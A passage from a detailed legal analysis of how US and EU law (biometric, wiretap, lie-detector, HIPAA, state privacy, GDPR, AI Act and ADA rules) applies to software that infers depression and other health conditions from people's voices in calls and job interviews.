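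Large groups can still make a case expensive. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) covers a ruling that allowed 1.2 million Alexa users to sue Amazon together over Voice ID. At $1,000 each, damages would be $1.2 billion. But Voice ID is designed to identify people, so a win for these users would be a weak guide to how courts would treat health scores.

### Texas and Washington

Texas also protects voiceprints, requiring companies to inform people and get their consent, which need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under this law, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a court filing against the company. Since January 2026, Texas has exempted the development of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify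 a specific person, so the statute is poorly suited to health scoring.

Washington's 2017 biometric statute is narrower still. It covers voiceprints that a company uses to identify a specific person, and it excludes audio recordings and "data generated therefrom", which would include a health score computed from a recording. Here too, only the attorney general can enforce the statute.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

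Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains the European Commission's interpretation of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

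The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the AI Act defines more broadly than Illinois does. The data need not be capable of identifying anyone, so the argument in *Delgado* over what a voiceprint is would not arise. Tone of voice and pauses both count as biometric data. The guidelines place software that infers emotions from written text outside the ban because text is not biometric data.

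This leaves a large gap for depression, because much of the evidence of it is in the words people use. An employer could transcribe interviews, delete the audio and run a depression model on the transcripts without breaking this particular rule. Kintsugi's published model takes audio as input, so it uses biometric data.

The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly to include contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* summarises the range as running from recruitment to dismissal.

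Under the guidelines, a call center may not use voice software to track its agents' emotions, but it may use such software on customers, for instance to help agents cope with angry callers. It may also use emotion recognition to train agents if the results never reach human-resources staff and cannot affect anyone's job. Software aimed at customers will sometimes pick up agents' voices too. The guidelines accept incidental capture of employees by comparable systems, such as those that scan a stadium crowd and also record security staff, if the employer guards against it and no employee suffers as a result.

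The medical exception covers only therapy with certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. Any use must be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and no more intrusive than the alternatives. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for either exception.

These limits conflict with what some vendors sell. Canary Speech sells burnout detection for call-center agents, which the guidelines explicitly exclude from the medical exception. Kang Hsu's example of the grieving pilot is harder. Grief is an emotion, so the ban applies, but the employer could point to the danger to passengers. The guidelines allow measuring anxiety where stress would create a specific danger, such as around hazardous machinery, as long as the employer does not use the result to judge performance.

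### Is depression an emotion?

The ban covers inferring depression only if that counts as inferring an emotion. Recital 18, in the Act's introduction, includes sadness, happiness, anger and shame among its examples of emotions. It excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue", and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers. According to the guidelines, "Identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition." Depression is an illness that usually involves sadness, so these passages can support arguments both for and against applying the ban.

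One argument for applying the ban is that software that detects depression from voice infers an emotional state and gives it a medical name. The guidelines say that "emotions" should be read broadly and warn against evading the ban by relabelling them as attitudes. They list detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition. They also state that a system to detect burnout or depression at work "would remain prohibited", which makes sense only if the ban covers such a system. Kintsugi's model also seems to respond more to general distress than to bodily symptoms, which supports this reading.

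There is a case that inferring depression from a person's voice is not emotion recognition under the EU AI Act. Clinicians diagnose depression from a pattern of symptoms, several of them bodily, and someone can screen positive without reporting low mood. The European Commission mentions depression when discussing the medical exception, so it may be assuming a system that works by reading emotions. Courts also tend to interpret prohibitions narrowly when they carry large fines. The Commission's guidelines describe a separate ban on using biometric data to infer certain sensitive traits, such as race, religion and sexual orientation. Health is not one of them, which suggests that legislators chose to regulate health inferences instead of banning them.

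The first case is stronger for existing software, since an employer would struggle to show that a tool trained on answers about sadness and hopelessness does not infer those feelings. A vendor could try to avoid the problem by selling the same score as a measure of fatigue. That should fail if the model still responds mainly to distress, but a regulator would have to test the model to establish whether it does.

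The ban on emotion recognition clearly does not cover screening for Parkinson's disease or a chest infection. An employer could therefore screen staff for Parkinson's without breaching the ban, but not for unhappiness, even though people have at least as much reason to keep Parkinson's private.

### What companies must tell customers in the EU

No equivalent ban protects customers, but since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required anyone using emotion recognition or "biometric categorisation" (assigning people to categories based on their biometric data) to inform the people exposed to it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

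For customers, it hardly matters whether depression counts as an emotion, because software that detects it either recognises emotions or sorts people by health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give a similar example, a system that infers early signs of disease from how patients walk. Once a company applies a cut-off to a score from 0 to 24, the score sorts people into categories, so a vendor cannot argue that it is only a number.

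The European Commission (2026) confirms in its guidelines on Article 50 that the duty to notify people covers software that analyses recordings afterwards as well as live. Budapest Bank, which scored each day's calls at night, would now have to tell its customers. Companies must give notice no later than a person's first exposure to the system, which makes it hard to run a new model lawfully on years of old calls. But the AI Act does not require a company to say why it is using the system. A recorded message saying "we use emotion recognition on this call" could meet this duty without mentioning depression. EU data-protection law, however, separately requires companies to explain their purposes and treats health data as especially sensitive.

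The Act also classes both kinds of system as "high-risk", which will bring further duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The draft guidelines count call-center software that judges customers' satisfaction from their voices as high-risk, whether or not it identifies them. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

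| What software infers from the voice | Worker or job applicant | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anger or sadness | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Allowed with notice |
| Depression or burnout | Banned, on the Commission's reading | Allowed with notice |
| Parkinson's disease | Allowed with notice under the AI Act | Allowed with notice |
| Tiredness | Outside the emotion rules | Outside the emotion rules |
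| Depression, from a transcript alone | Outside the emotion rules | Outside the emotion rules |

### Who must agree to a recording

In the United States, the law on recording calls matters more than the law on biometrics because it covers every call. The federal Wiretap Act allows recording if one party to the call consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An insurer is a party to its own calls, so it can give that consent itself. A suit against a dental group and its phone provider, RingCentral, brought under the federal Act alone, alleged that RingCentral's software transcribed patients' calls and analysed their sentiment without their knowledge. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the suit in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

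California is one of about a dozen states that require everyone's consent to record a conversation. Its Invasion of Privacy Act lets people claim $5,000 per violation. One section covers confidential conversations, and another covers calls involving mobile or cordless phones. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the second section applies to the parties to a call as well as outsiders (Seyfarth, *California Supreme Courts Holds That Recording Cell Phone Calls Without Consent*, 2021). A company therefore needs a customer's consent to record their mobile call.

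In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge weakened that protection by ruling, in favor of the pizza chain Papa John's, that the mobile-phone section does not cover internet-based calls. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) calls this a fundamental shift, but the article is advice for defendants, and other judges need not follow the ruling. Many call centers now use internet lines, and a caller has no way to tell which ones do. The section on confidential conversations may still apply to a call about someone's health.

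### The AI vendor as eavesdropper

Another part of California's Act forbids outsiders from listening in on a call without everyone's consent. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as a home-improvement chain and a mobile network argued that Google was the outsider. The companies used Google's call-center product, which can talk to callers itself or support a human agent, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google replied that it only supplied a tool, like the maker of a tape recorder.

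Judges had split on how to decide whether a vendor was a tool or an eavesdropper. Some asked whether the vendor had used the calls for its own purposes. The judge in *Ambriz* asked whether it was capable of doing so, and in February 2025 allowed the case to continue, as Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains. The capability test helps callers because they can read a vendor's terms of service but cannot see what happens on its servers. In August 2025, a judge allowed a customer who had phoned Domino's to sue ConverseNow, whose software took the order, under California's law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).

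Capability may not be enough to keep a case in federal court. Plaintiffs there must have suffered a concrete injury, and in *Popa*, a later case about website tracking, the Ninth Circuit found none because the company had collected nothing embarrassing or private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) predicts that defendants will use *Popa* against the dozen or more suits that followed *Ambriz*. A caller scored for depression would have a much stronger argument against *Popa* than one who ordered a pizza, since few facts are more private, but would first need to learn that the score existed.

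*Ambriz* also depends on the involvement of an outside vendor. If an insurer downloaded Kintsugi's model and ran it on its own computers, no third party would have access to the call.

### Why consent to recording need not cover analysis

The notice "This call may be recorded for quality and training purposes" covers only keeping the audio and using it to check or improve the company's service. Callers who stay on the line have some idea what that involves. But few people know that software can infer health from speech, so staying on the line can hardly mean that they accept a depression score.

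US courts have long recognised that consent can have limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employee knew that the company monitored sales calls, but a supervisor also listened to a personal call about a job interview. The appeals court held that the employee's consent to the monitoring of sales calls did not cover personal ones.

The company's best reply is that wiretap law controls the capture of a conversation, not the later use of a lawful recording. *Watkins* concerned which calls the employer could hear, while a health score comes from a call the company was entitled to record. This reply is strong under the federal Act, particularly for software that runs after the call ends. It is weaker if a vendor's software analyses the call live, because California's ban on outside listeners then applies to the analysis itself.

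Other statutes tie consent to a purpose. Under the Illinois Act, a company must explain in writing why it is collecting a voiceprint before it obtains a release, so a notice about quality checks would not authorise voiceprints made for health scoring. EU law requires the notice to mention the emotion or categorisation software, not only the recording. The Highmark members had agreed to similar wording, which would not satisfy either law if that law applied to them.

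### Voice analysis as a lie detector

One section of California's Act does regulate analysis. *Penal Code section 637.3* (Public.Law) forbids using a system that examines "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether someone's statements are true, unless the person gives express written consent in advance. Injured people can claim their losses or $1,000, whichever is greater. According to Bloomberg Law's *New Class Action Complaints Target Voice Authentication Security*, legislators were responding to the lie-detector technology of the 1970s, and hardly anyone used the section for decades.

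Customers of the broker Fidelity tried to use section 637.3 of California's Penal Code against a system that recognised callers by voice. They argued that checking whether callers are who they claim to be is checking whether they are telling the truth. A federal court rejected this argument in February 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Fidelity Escapes Class Action Over Caller Voiceprint ID System* (2023) reported. The opinion, summarised in Midpage's *Balanzar v. Fidelity Brokerage Services*, limits the section to lie detection.

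A depression score by itself is therefore outside the section, even though the software may measure the same tremor and pitch as a stress analyser. The "lying indicators" that Modulate advertises would fall within it if a company used them on Californians without written consent. A health score used to check an answer arguably would too. For example, a life insurer might ask an applicant by phone about any history of depression, then use software to compare the applicant's denial with their voice. The insurer would then be using the voice to decide whether a statement is true.

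The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 similarly bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, on job applicants and employees. Its exceptions, such as the one for theft investigations, allow only polygraph tests, so a private employer may not use voice analysis to judge honesty even where it could use a polygraph. Government employers are exempt. Like California's section, the Act applies only when the employer wants an opinion on someone's honesty.

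In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant argued that a HireVue video interview broke Massachusetts's lie-detector law because software had analysed the recording and helped to rate qualities such as integrity. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024. The applicant would have no such claim if the software had scored the recording only for "energy", even if a low score indicated depression.

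## Health-privacy and data-protection law

In the United States, whether the main federal health-privacy statute protects information depends on who holds it. A health insurer must safeguard a depression score, but the same score in an employer's files has no such protection under that statute. EU law bases protection on what the information reveals, whoever holds it.

### Who has to follow HIPAA

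The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs health plans, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process their bills. It also governs their contractors, known as business associates. A vendor that scores calls for a health insurer is a business associate, but it has no HIPAA duties when it sells the same software to a bank.

HIPAA's definition of health information covers inferred conditions because it includes anything recorded that relates to someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, even if no doctor was involved. If an insurer such as Highmark computes a depression score from a member's call, HIPAA protects the score much as it protects a diagnosis. Employers and life insurers can also create health information under this definition, but HIPAA's privacy rules do not apply to them.

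Congress left life and casualty insurers off HIPAA's list of health plans, according to US health department commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. The list also excludes policies that provide only "excepted benefits", such as disability-income insurance. It includes long-term care insurers, so if one held a Parkinson's score inferred from voice, HIPAA would cover it.

HIPAA's definition of protected health information, reproduced in Interhack's *Part 160*, excludes employment records that a covered organisation, such as a hospital, holds as an employer. Canary Speech's hospital software analyses the voices of patients and clinicians at the same time. HIPAA would protect the patient's score, but not a nurse's burnout score in a personnel file.

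Many large US employers also pay for their staff's medical care through a group health plan. HIPAA bars the plan from giving managers health information for employment decisions without the employee's authorisation. HIPAA would not apply, however, if a manager ran software that screens for depression on the company's own call recordings. Similarly, Amazon's pharmacy must follow HIPAA and would need customers' authorisation to share their prescriptions for training a voice model, but HIPAA does not cover what Alexa records.

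### What HIPAA lets a health insurer do

HIPAA restricts the disclosure of health information more than its creation. A health plan may use members' information without their permission for "health care operations", which include quality assessment, case management, underwriting and setting premiums. The main exception is genetic information, which most plans may not use for underwriting. Insurance law therefore determines whether an insurer may charge someone more because of a depression score.

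A health plan must publish a notice describing how it uses health information, but the notice can give general descriptions with examples and need not mention voice analysis. A health insurer could therefore score members' calls for depression without telling them about the scoring and still comply with HIPAA if it used the scores for case management.

Members have a right to see such scores because HIPAA regulations (eCFR) give them access to records that a plan uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. A member can ask the plan to amend a wrong score and, if it refuses, add a statement of disagreement. People cannot sue under HIPAA and can only complain to the US health department.

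### Washington's law on inferred health data

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. The act's definition of consumer health data (Washington State Legislature, *RCW 19.373.010*) includes information that a business derives from "nonhealth information", including by machine learning, to link someone to a health condition. A depression score computed from a call about a phone bill fits this definition almost exactly.

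The Act also defines "collecting" data to include inferring it, so a company collects health data when its software produces the score, even if it recorded the call lawfully months earlier. The company needs the customer's consent for the specific purpose of the score, unless the score is necessary for something the customer requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. This rule partly answers Joseph Turow's objection that people sign away their voices in terms they cannot evaluate.

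According to Terms.Law's *Washington My Health My Data Act*, the Act also covers non-residents whose health data a business collects in Washington. If Amazon, which has its headquarters in Seattle, inferred Alexa customers' health on computers in the state, customers elsewhere could argue that the Act protects them.

Customers can sue under the state's consumer-protection law, but they must show harm to their business or property. A higher premium caused by a secret score would qualify, but distress alone probably would not. The first private suit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps rather than voice data.

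The Act does not protect people at work, because it excludes anyone "acting in an employment context". CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, also notes in its summary that employee data is outside the Act (CCIA, 2023). It is unsettled whether the exclusion covers job applicants, who are not yet employees but are not really acting in a household context during an interview.

Washington's Act may not cover life insurers either. It exempts information that companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial-privacy law, which mainly restricts what financial firms share with outsiders. An applicant could argue that a firm that secretly infers depression is not acting "under" that law. If the argument failed, neither HIPAA nor Washington's Act would cover a life insurer that scored phone applications.

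### California and other states

Unlike other states' general privacy laws, California's Consumer Privacy Act covers job applicants and employees as well as customers. It applies mainly to larger businesses and treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it generated them itself. An applicant can therefore ask an employer for any health score it has on them, even without knowing whether one exists.

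The California Act is weaker on consent. Businesses must tell people what they collect and why, and people can limit some uses of sensitive information, including information "collected and analyzed" concerning their health. But a business does not have to ask permission first, and individuals can sue only over certain data breaches.

Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer applicants' or workers' health from systematic observation of them. The assessment is an internal document, so it would not alert the people being scored.

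Recent California cases concern related practices. In July 2025 the website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the attorney general accused it of giving advertisers article titles that suggested a reader had a particular diagnosis. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to tell job applicants about their privacy rights. In January 2026 it fined Datamasters, a data broker that had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, only $45,000 for failing to register.

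Other states' definitions differ in ways that matter for voice scores:

- Nevada and Connecticut protect data that a business uses to identify someone's health condition, so an unanalysed recording would not qualify but a score would.
- Virginia protects data revealing a health "diagnosis", and a vendor could argue that a depression score is not one.
- Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, forbids collecting sensitive data unless it is strictly necessary for a product or service the customer requested. This comes closest to the ban that Turow wants, though it does not cover employees.

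### The Federal Trade Commission and credit-reporting law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any state. A company that told callers it was recording them "for quality and training purposes" and then scored them for depression could face a deception charge. The FTC has less power over insurers, because federal law leaves much of their business to the states. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under its general powers. Amazon's $25 million penalty over Alexa recordings was imposed under a separate law protecting children.

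The FTC has treated the sale of inferred health information as unfair. In January 2025 it finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, a data broker it had accused of selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion based on their phones' location data. Because the case concerned selling inferences to others, it is a weaker precedent against an employer that uses voice-based health scores only internally.

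The Fair Credit Reporting Act may matter more to job applicants. It covers companies that evaluate people and sell the results to employers, insurers or lenders. Its definition of medical information includes data "derived from" a person that relates to their physical or mental health, which fits a health score based on voice. If the Act applied, the vendor would need the applicant's consent before supplying such a score. The employer would have to warn the applicant before rejecting them because of the score, and the applicant could dispute errors.

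Vendors can reply that they only provide software and that the employer does the evaluating. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, advised that the Act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but withdrew the advice in May 2025. The Act would probably not cover an employer that downloaded Kintsugi's model and ran it itself, because no outside company would be supplying a report.

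### Inferred health data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to employers, insurers and platforms. Article 9 forbids processing data concerning health unless one of ten exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice has read such terms broadly since the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, in which a Swedish church volunteer wrote on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, the court held that health information covers all aspects of a person's physical and mental health.

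Two later rulings extended the protection to inferences. One, case C-184/20 (2022), concerned officials' declarations of interests, which Lithuania had published online with the names of their partners. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from a partner's name. The court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply, even though Lithuania had not made the deduction itself.

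Case C-21/23 (2024) concerned a German pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Customers gave their names, addresses and orders. The court held that these were health data even though a customer might have been buying for someone else, because a degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer was enough.

The court did not say how probable the conclusion must be. Someone who orders hay-fever tablets probably has hay fever, whereas only about 21% of the employees flagged in the earlier workforce example have depression. A court is still unlikely to accept a company's argument that so weak a score reveals nothing about health, because the company would be using the score as evidence of health and labelling it "probable depression". A low score would count too, since it describes the person as probably well. Article 9 would therefore protect all 10,000 employees,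 not only the 3,320 whom the software flagged.

### When a recording becomes health data

A company that only stores recordings has drawn no conclusion about anyone's health. It would need an Article 9 exception to keep them if they were health data from the start, but it could keep them for years under the ordinary rules if they became health data only when analyzed.

There is a serious argument that Article 9 applies from the moment a voice is recorded. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the article applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain sensitive information. In the Lithuanian case, it was enough that such information could be deduced. Bäckström's view that a recording discloses whatever software could extract from it also supports this argument.

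Taken literally, though, this would make nearly every voicemail, podcast and recorded meeting health data. Under the EU data-protection regulators' 2020 guidelines on video, ordinary footage does not fall under Article 9 merely because it shows someone wearing glasses, but it does once somebody processes it to deduce sensitive information. datenschutz notizen similarly suggests that voice recordings may become health data when a company applies technology that can infer health information from them.

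That is the more workable rule, and it should cover a company that stores calls in order to score them later. But it leaves old archives available to anyone who later decides to score them. The GDPR provides some protection there, because a company must tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, and that purpose must usually be compatible with the original one. For example, datenschutz notizen says that when someone phones to ask about their health insurance, the insurer should not analyse their voice for undisclosed conditions.

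The blog also suggests that companies could store recordings with an altered pitch so that nobody can identify voice biomarkers in them. The Parkinson's experiments on anonymised speech show that this would not work reliably, because much of the evidence of the disease is in the timing of speech.

### Consent, access and automated decisions in the EU

Covert scoring cannot rely on explicit consent, the best-known exception in Article 9. Employers would struggle to rely on it even if they disclosed the scoring, because regulators consider that employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. Other exceptions cover duties under employment law and occupational medicine, but they require a legal basis and safeguards such as a professional bound by secrecy, and a burnout score on a manager's dashboard has neither. An insurer could obtain valid consent from a customer if the customer could refuse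 without penalty.

The law under which Hungary penalised Budapest Bank allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A closer parallel for health is the case of the clothing retailer H&M, which the Hamburg regulator fined €35.3 million in 2020. Managers at its service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' symptoms and diagnoses, some gathered in friendly conversations after sick leave. The notes came to light only because a technical error made them visible across the company for a few hours.

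People can also look for a score themselves by asking a company, under Article 15, what personal data it holds about them. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were the candidate's personal data, so an inferred health score should qualify too. A rejected applicant can make a request without suspecting a depression score, but must trust the company to include any such score in its reply.

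Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic rejection. It is stricter when the decision uses health data. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A vendor that sells health scores to employers could therefore be responsible for the decision even though the employer rejects the applicant. In February 2025, in a case about a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data.

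### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission came close to removing much of this protection in 2025. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. Traits deduced through profiling would no longer have qualified automatically, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that infers an illness from an employee's lunchtime visits to a clinic. A score inferred from the employee's voice would have lost protection for the same reason.

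The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published that November, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025) reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data-protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

The omnibus had not changed the GDPR by October 2026. It consists of two proposals, and the one amending the AI Act is already law, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The one amending the GDPR still needs agreement between the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. The Council settled its position on 21 October. Earlier that month, the Parliament's groups were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

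The Commission also wanted information to stop counting as personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person. A vendor that received recordings without names could have used this to claim that the GDPR did not cover its scoring. The Council kept the existing definition instead, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The proposals on AI are still under consideration. One would allow sensitive data to remain in AI training sets and models where removing it would take disproportionate effort. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warns that this would weaken protection for inferred data. However, under the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the exception would not apply where a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. The developer of a depression detector needs data on who is depressed, so it could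 not use the exception, but the developer of a general speech model might be able to if its recordings happened to include ill people.

The Council's text would also make it easier to justify using personal data for AI in general, by presuming that companies usually have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The presumption concerns ordinary personal data and would not by itself permit health scoring. But if a plain recording is not yet health data, a company could more easily train speech models on years of customer calls, and those models could later be adapted to detect illness.

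Changes to access requests could matter most to people whom a company has scored in secret. The Commission proposed that people should be "as specific as possible" and that a company could treat overly broad requests as excessive, but someone who does not know that a score exists can hardly ask for it specifically. The Council's May draft deleted that wording but gave other examples of abuse, including requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer might try to use against a worker gathering evidence for a claim. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), an article on a trade-union study of the proposal. The Council's October position still included changes on "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler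 compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

### Whether a false health label is protected

A law that protected only true health information would miss most of the people a weak test flags, because most of them do not have the condition. EU law is clearest on this, since the court in the Meta case held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the information is correct. HIPAA protects information that "relates to" someone's health, which does not require the information to be true.

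Washington's Act less clearly covers false scores. It protects information that "identifies" a person's health status, and a company could argue that a false score identifies nothing. The better reading is that the Act still applies, because its clause on inferences also covers information used to "associate" someone with a condition, and a false label does that.

| Law | Does it bind an employer? | Does it bind a life insurer? | Does it cover a false label? | How to contest the label |
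|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | No | No | Yes | Ask for an amendment |
| Washington's Act | Not for its staff | Largely exempt | Probably | Have it deleted, or sue |
| California's Act | Yes, if large enough | Partly exempt | Yes | Ask for a correction |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | If a vendor supplies the score | If a vendor supplies the score | Yes | Dispute it |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Have it corrected or erased, or sue |

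The FTC has treated false labels as a harm in themselves. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff had followed some of them around shops or accused them in front of others. The same reasoning could apply to a business that treated healthy customers as ill because of a voice score.

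Correcting a false score is harder than correcting a wrong address. A company can reply that its record is accurate because the software did predict a PHQ-8 depression score of 12. A healthy person would then have to show that the prediction was wrong, perhaps with a doctor's letter or a completed questionnaire, and so give the company better health information than it had. Erasure avoids this problem, because the GDPR lets a person demand that a company delete data it processed unlawfully, and a covert health score is unlawful whether it is right or wrong.

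## Disability-discrimination and insurance law

Privacy law mostly governs whether a company may create a health score, while discrimination law governs how the company may use it. In US hiring, discrimination law also bars employers from testing applicants' health before making a job offer. Insurers have more freedom because assessing people's risks is part of their business.

### Before and after a job offer

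The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers employers with at least 15 employees. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it against private employers. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995), an employer may not conduct a medical examination or ask questions likely to reveal a disability before offering someone a job, even if it plans to look at the results only after making the offer.

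After making a conditional offer, an employer may carry out medical examinations unrelated to the job if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job and keeps the results confidential. If it then withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason is "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

The rules tighten again once someone starts work, because any medical examination must then be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under EEOC guidance on current employees, an employer generally needs objective evidence that a medical condition is making a particular employee unable to do the job or dangerous. A call center that scores every agent for burnout has no such evidence about most of them. The ADA also allows voluntary health programmes, but covert screening isn't voluntary because employees don't know about it.

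These rules restrict the timing of an employer's tests more than their secrecy. Suppose an employer makes conditional offers to 50 people and then runs depression software on their interview recordings. It could argue that the examination took place after the offer, as the ADA allows. Using the results would be harder, because the employer would struggle to defend such a test as a business necessity. If the software had 71% sensitivity and specificity and 10% of the group had depression, it would flag about 17 people, 13 of whom would not have depression.

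The ADA also requires employers to keep medical information in separate, confidential files. This partly fills a gap in HIPAA, which does not protect a nurse's burnout score in a hospital's personnel records. But the ADA's rule applies only if the voice test counts as medical.

### Is a voice score a medical examination?

The EEOC counts any procedure or test that seeks information about someone's impairments or health as a medical examination. It lists eight questions to help decide unclear cases. The table shows how they apply to a model trained on depression questionnaires and to a "confidence" score trained on recruiters' opinions of past applicants.

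| The EEOC's question | Depression model | "Confidence" score |
|---|---|---|
| Does a health professional give the test? | No | No |
| Does a health professional interpret it? | No | No |
| Did its makers design it to reveal an impairment or state of health? | Yes | No |
| Is the employer trying to learn about health? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Is it invasive? | No | No |
| Does it measure physical responses or how well someone does a task? | Mostly physical responses | Some of each |
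| Do people normally take it in a medical setting? | Sometimes | No |
| Does it use medical equipment? | No | No |

One "yes" answer may be enough to make a test medical, however many answers are "no". The depression model is designed to reveal a health condition, and an employer would have little other reason to run it on interviews. Poor accuracy would not help the employer, because the definition depends on the test's purpose.

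The question about physical responses also suggests that the depression model is a medical examination. In the EEOC's example, asking applicants to carry a heavy box is not a medical examination, but it becomes one if the employer then takes their blood pressure. Similarly, a recruiter may judge whether customers could understand an applicant, since speaking clearly is part of many jobs, but measuring the jitter in the applicant's vocal folds is closer to taking blood pressure.

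A vendor's best counter-argument comes from a footnote in the same guidance. The EEOC does not treat a polygraph as a medical examination, because it measures changes in the body only to judge whether someone believes what they are saying. A vendor could argue that its software also measures physical changes for a purpose other than health. This argument might work for a lie detector or a real test of sales skills, but not for a score meant to detect depression.

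### A "confidence" score that tracks depression

The closest precedent is *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Rent-A-Center required staff who wanted promotion to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). The MMPI has scales for depression, paranoia and mania, and clinicians can use high scores to help diagnose some psychiatric disorders. Rent-A-Center scored all the tests together and refused to consider anyone for promotion who had more than 12 "weighted deviations". Three brothers who worked there exceeded the limit and sued on behalf of staff at 106 stores.

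Rent-A-Center argued that it was measuring personality and passing moods, and suggested that someone might score high on the depression scale after losing their keys that morning. The judges asked why a company would want to deny someone a promotion for that. They reasoned that the test either predicted poorly who would make a good manager or measured more than mood.

The company also pointed out that no psychologist interpreted the results and that it used a scoring method meant for employment. The court replied that the effect was similar however the company scored the test. Someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and could lose the promotion. The court ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was partly designed to reveal mental illness and it harmed the prospects of people with such an illness.

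The ruling would apply almost directly to an employer that ran Kintsugi's model on interviews and renamed the result "confidence", because the model would still be trained to predict scores on a depression questionnaire.

Software trained only on recruiters' ratings is a harder case. It might give depressed applicants low scores because they speak quietly and slowly, but a score that tracks depression by accident is probably not a medical examination, because the *Karraker* court relied on the test's design as well as its effect. Emotion-recognition software, which can pick up signs of depression, falls somewhere between this software and a test designed to detect depression. If a vendor also sold the same analysis to clinics as a depression screen, an applicant could use those sales as evidence of its purpose.

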